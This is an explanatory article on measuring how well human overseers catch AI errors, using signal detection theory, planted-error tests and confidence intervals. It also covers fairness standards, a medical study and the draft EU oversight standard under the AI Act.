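A trial of human oversight has to count both the AI errors that overseers miss and the correct outputs they override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing both with signal detection theory, where the signal that overseers try to detect is an error in the AI's output.

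| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarise the table:

hit rate H = hits / (hits + misses)

false alarm rate F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

The theory uses these rates to separate two things. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily they treat an output as wrong, given the evidence they see. (In medical studies, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate.)

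The standard model assumes that every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. For correct outputs, the amounts form a bell curve. For wrong outputs, they form a second curve of the same width, shifted towards stronger evidence. The overseer overrides whenever the evidence passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

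d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. An overseer who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to override, and a negative c means they override readily.

Separating d′ from c helps an employer choose a remedy. Access to the original CV may raise d′ because the recruiter has better evidence. A manager who complains about every override will probably raise c, so the recruiter will make fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

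### How oversight can add errors

Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions to shortlist or reject an applicant, and 50 are wrong. The recruiter overrides 30 of the wrong decisions and 95 of the 950 correct ones, which gives a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Because 20 of the original errors remain and the recruiter has added 95 new ones, the total rises from 50 to 115.

For oversight to reduce the number of errors, the hits must outnumber the false alarms. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, this means:

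F < H × e / (1 − e)

With a hit rate of 60% and 5% of outputs wrong, a recruiter reduces errors only if the false alarm rate stays below about 3.2%, or 30 of the 950 correct decisions. This limit falls as the software becomes more accurate. If only ten of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, a recruiter with the same hit rate would have to wrongly overturn no more than five correct ones to reduce errors.

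The recruiter in the example has a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51, so they are already somewhat reluctant to override. But they are not reluctant enough when correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Telling them to be more cautious would stop their overrides from doing more harm than good, but would achieve little else. In the model, the best possible threshold for someone with this d′ leads to about ten overrides, about six of them right, and reduces errors from 50 to about 47. To do much better, the recruiter has to become better at recognising wrong decisions, for instance through more information or training.

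This assumes that every error does the same amount of harm. If missing a wrong decision does more than about three times as much harm as overriding a correct one, the recruiter who made 30 hits and 95 false alarms has reduced the total harm despite adding errors. The difference could easily be that large for an insulin pump, where a missed overdose may kill the patient and an unnecessary override may only lead the doctor to recalculate the dose. In hiring, the relative harm depends on whether the mistake adds someone to the shortlist or removes them.

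The choice of participants matters for the same reason. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which non-experts did a simulated medical task. The paper notes that doctors usually give false positives and false negatives different weight, while these participants may not have. A provider that tests a medical system on non-experts could therefore measure a threshold that doctors would not use.

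### What is the right answer on fairness?

A tester can count hits and false alarms only if they know which outputs are wrong. This is easy to establish when the software has misread a date, but much harder when the question is whether a shortlist is fair, because fairness has several definitions and a shortlist cannot always meet all of them.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women are suitable. Inviting every suitable applicant treats suitable men and women alike, but gives interviews to 50% of the men and only 40% of the women. To invite equal shares, the employer would have to leave out ten suitable men or add ten women who are not suitable. Whether a recruiter who overrides the ranking to equalise the shares is correcting an error or making one therefore depends on the definition of fairness.

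Langer, Baum and Schlicker conclude that anyone who applies signal detection to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) shows how a test can work once that standard is chosen. In most of its five studies, participants learned a rule for deciding from three performance scores whether an employee deserved a pay rise. They then saw employees' names, portraits and scores, along with a panel's decisions, and flagged the decisions they suspected of bias. Because the rule determined who deserved a rise, the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong.

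Expectations about who typically suffers discrimination changed how readily people flagged a decision. Whether the decision caused harm, such as the refusal of a pay rise, had a large effect on this readiness (response bias) but only a small one on how well people distinguished discriminatory decisions from fair ones (sensitivity). Recruiters could therefore flag more cases after a course on discrimination without getting better at finding the right ones.

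The method tests whether people notice departures from a rule, not whether the rule is fair. If the employer's rule treated unbroken employment as merit, the test would count it as an error when a recruiter put the returning mother back on the shortlist. People who know equality law, and preferably some who have had a similar career gap, should review the rule before anyone uses it to grade recruiters.

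### How much can planted errors prove?

AESIA recommends using its forced-error mode before a system goes live and again as a training exercise. The test environment should have data and cases like those in real use, but the mode must not be used in the live system, because a deliberate error there could cause a real mistake.

Suppose a firm plants 50 errors and recruiters catch 40. The observed hit rate is 80%, but another 50 errors might have given a different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate and n the number of planted errors, its two ends are:

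[p + k²/2n ± k × √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n), with k = 1.96

If a firm repeated such a test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. More planted errors make the interval narrower:

| Planted errors | Caught | Observed hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

If the firm assumes in its risk assessment that recruiters catch at least 75% of errors, catching 40 out of 50 does not confirm that assumption. At the same observed rate of 80%, the firm would need about 290 planted errors before the lower end of the interval reached 75%.

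The test also needs many correct outputs. If recruiters wrongly override one of 50 correct decisions, the observed false alarm rate is 2%, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%, so the firm could not tell whether the true rate was below the 3.2% limit in the earlier example.

These intervals account only for chance, and they are valid only if each answer is independent of the others. If one recruiter checked all 50 errors, the result is little evidence of how well their colleagues would do. If ten recruiters checked five each, one badly trained recruiter could account for most of the misses, and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated.

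Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Testers can plant only the errors they have thought of, so they can't plant a penalty nobody knows about. They might also plant errors too densely. At a realistic rate of 5%, 50 errors require 1,000 applications, so a firm might save time by putting them among 100 instead. But a recruiter who finds an error in every second file is likely to look harder than one who finds an error in every twentieth.

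An employer could make the test more realistic by adding invented applicants to the daily ranking without telling recruiters which files are tests. The software would remove them before the shortlist goes out. But if the removal failed, an invented applicant could take a real applicant's place on the shortlist, the kind of accident AESIA's rule is meant to prevent.

### What counts as a pass?

The overall result can be poor even when the hit rate is high, so the tester also needs something to compare that result with. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible criteria. Oversight might count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person would without AI.

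Their experiment shows how much the choice matters. They told 48 doctors and final-year medical students that an AI system for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. Each participant then judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI classified 90% of the recordings correctly in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, to give participants an extra sign that something was wrong.

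In the first block, when the AI worked well, participants were right 81% of the time. This was worse than the AI alone, so the pair failed the first criterion. In the other three blocks, when the AI did not work well, participants did better than the AI but worse than people without its advice, so the pair failed the second criterion. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and participants were right 58% of the time, which suggests they accepted 42% of its mistakes.

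After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants reported on their own that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system. A tester should therefore measure separately whether overseers correct individual outputs and whether they realise the system is failing. Someone who overrides six outputs in a row without noticing the pattern will not think to press the stop button.

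Half the participants judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their results. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. This is further evidence that a firm should test a safeguard on its own system even if the safeguard has worked elsewhere.

The experiment had limits that a compliance test would need to avoid. The AI's accuracy only went down, so fatigue or the order of the blocks may explain part of the result. The last block contained no correct outputs, so it could not show whether participants would also have overridden good advice. Participants also had no patient in front of them and no other work to do.

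Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight, which a test could use. At the first level, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, they also find and correct its errors. At the third, people and AI together do better than either would alone. The recruiter with 30 hits and 95 false alarms can find errors but falls far short of the third level. A regulator would still have to decide which level to require for a ranking system.

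### What does the draft European standard say about testing?

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, could turn some of these choices into common rules. According to DIN, it contains requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector and are mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. When AESIA published its guideline in December 2025, it still expected one standard to cover oversight, logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own part.

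DIN's contents list shows a main clause on human oversight and a shorter one on documentation. The main clause starts with objectives and risk management. Its part on measures the deployer carries out includes the heading "Limitations on residual risk". Separate headings cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and bringing the system to a safe state.

Subclause 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias", comes right after a subclause on awareness of the bias, so the draft treats testing for the bias as separate from telling people about it. The next clause starts on the same page as 5.5.2, so 5.5.2 is less than a page long and has little room for detail on how many errors to plant, whom to test or what result is good enough.

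The title also covers only people accepting too much of the AI's output, not people overruling it when it is right. A firm that tested recruiters only for accepting too much would never count the 95 correct decisions they changed to wrong ones. None of the headings is about testing how well oversight works overall, though requirements on this could appear under one of them, such as the one on selecting and documenting measures.

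In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, wrote that the standard on oversight should define the criteria for testing how effectively oversight measures prevent or minimise risks, "involving natural persons as required". The Centre accepts that a standard cannot prescribe measures for every system, but it wants the results to be verifiable. A test of automation bias alone would be unlikely to meet that expectation.

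### What would citation change?

The standard was still a draft in early December, two months after the German public enquiry closed. The committee can change the text in response to comments, so a firm that bases its test on the current subclause may have to redo the test.

EN 18286, the AI Act standard on quality management, gives a rough idea of how long the oversight standard might take. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. About nine months later, on 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that it was the first standard for the Act to be cited. If the oversight standard took as long, it would be cited in July 2027, five months before the duties for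 recruitment software begin. One precedent is weak evidence, though, and a dispute over what to test could easily delay the oversight standard further.

If the Official Journal cites the oversight standard, a system that meets the standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that it covers. Annex ZA of the draft matches the standard's clauses to those requirements. If the final version makes a test for automation bias compulsory and the annex links it to Article 14(4)(b), a firm will have to run the test to get the presumption for that point. A firm could still use its own method, but it would have to convince an authority that the method is good enough.

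### Other documents on the way

ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, is an international draft. The German enquiry on it ended on 16 February 2026, according to DIN (2025). Langer, Lazar and Baum expected it to help guide compliance tests. It will probably have little legal weight in the EU because, as the Joint Research Centre points out, documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. A provider could still use methods from it.

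The European Commission has a draft template for deployers to use in the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and its questions follow the list in Article 27(1). The Commission plans to offer the template as an automated online tool. The AI Office has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and the Commission says comments are open until 15 January 2027.

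That exercise tests the form rather than the people doing the oversight. A city could describe its oversight by naming its recruiters and copying the measures from the software firm's instructions. It could also report how many planted errors its recruiters caught (say, 40 of 50) and how many correct rankings they changed, but Article 27(1) does not require those figures. Once the template is final, the city will have to use it and update its answers if anything it described changes.
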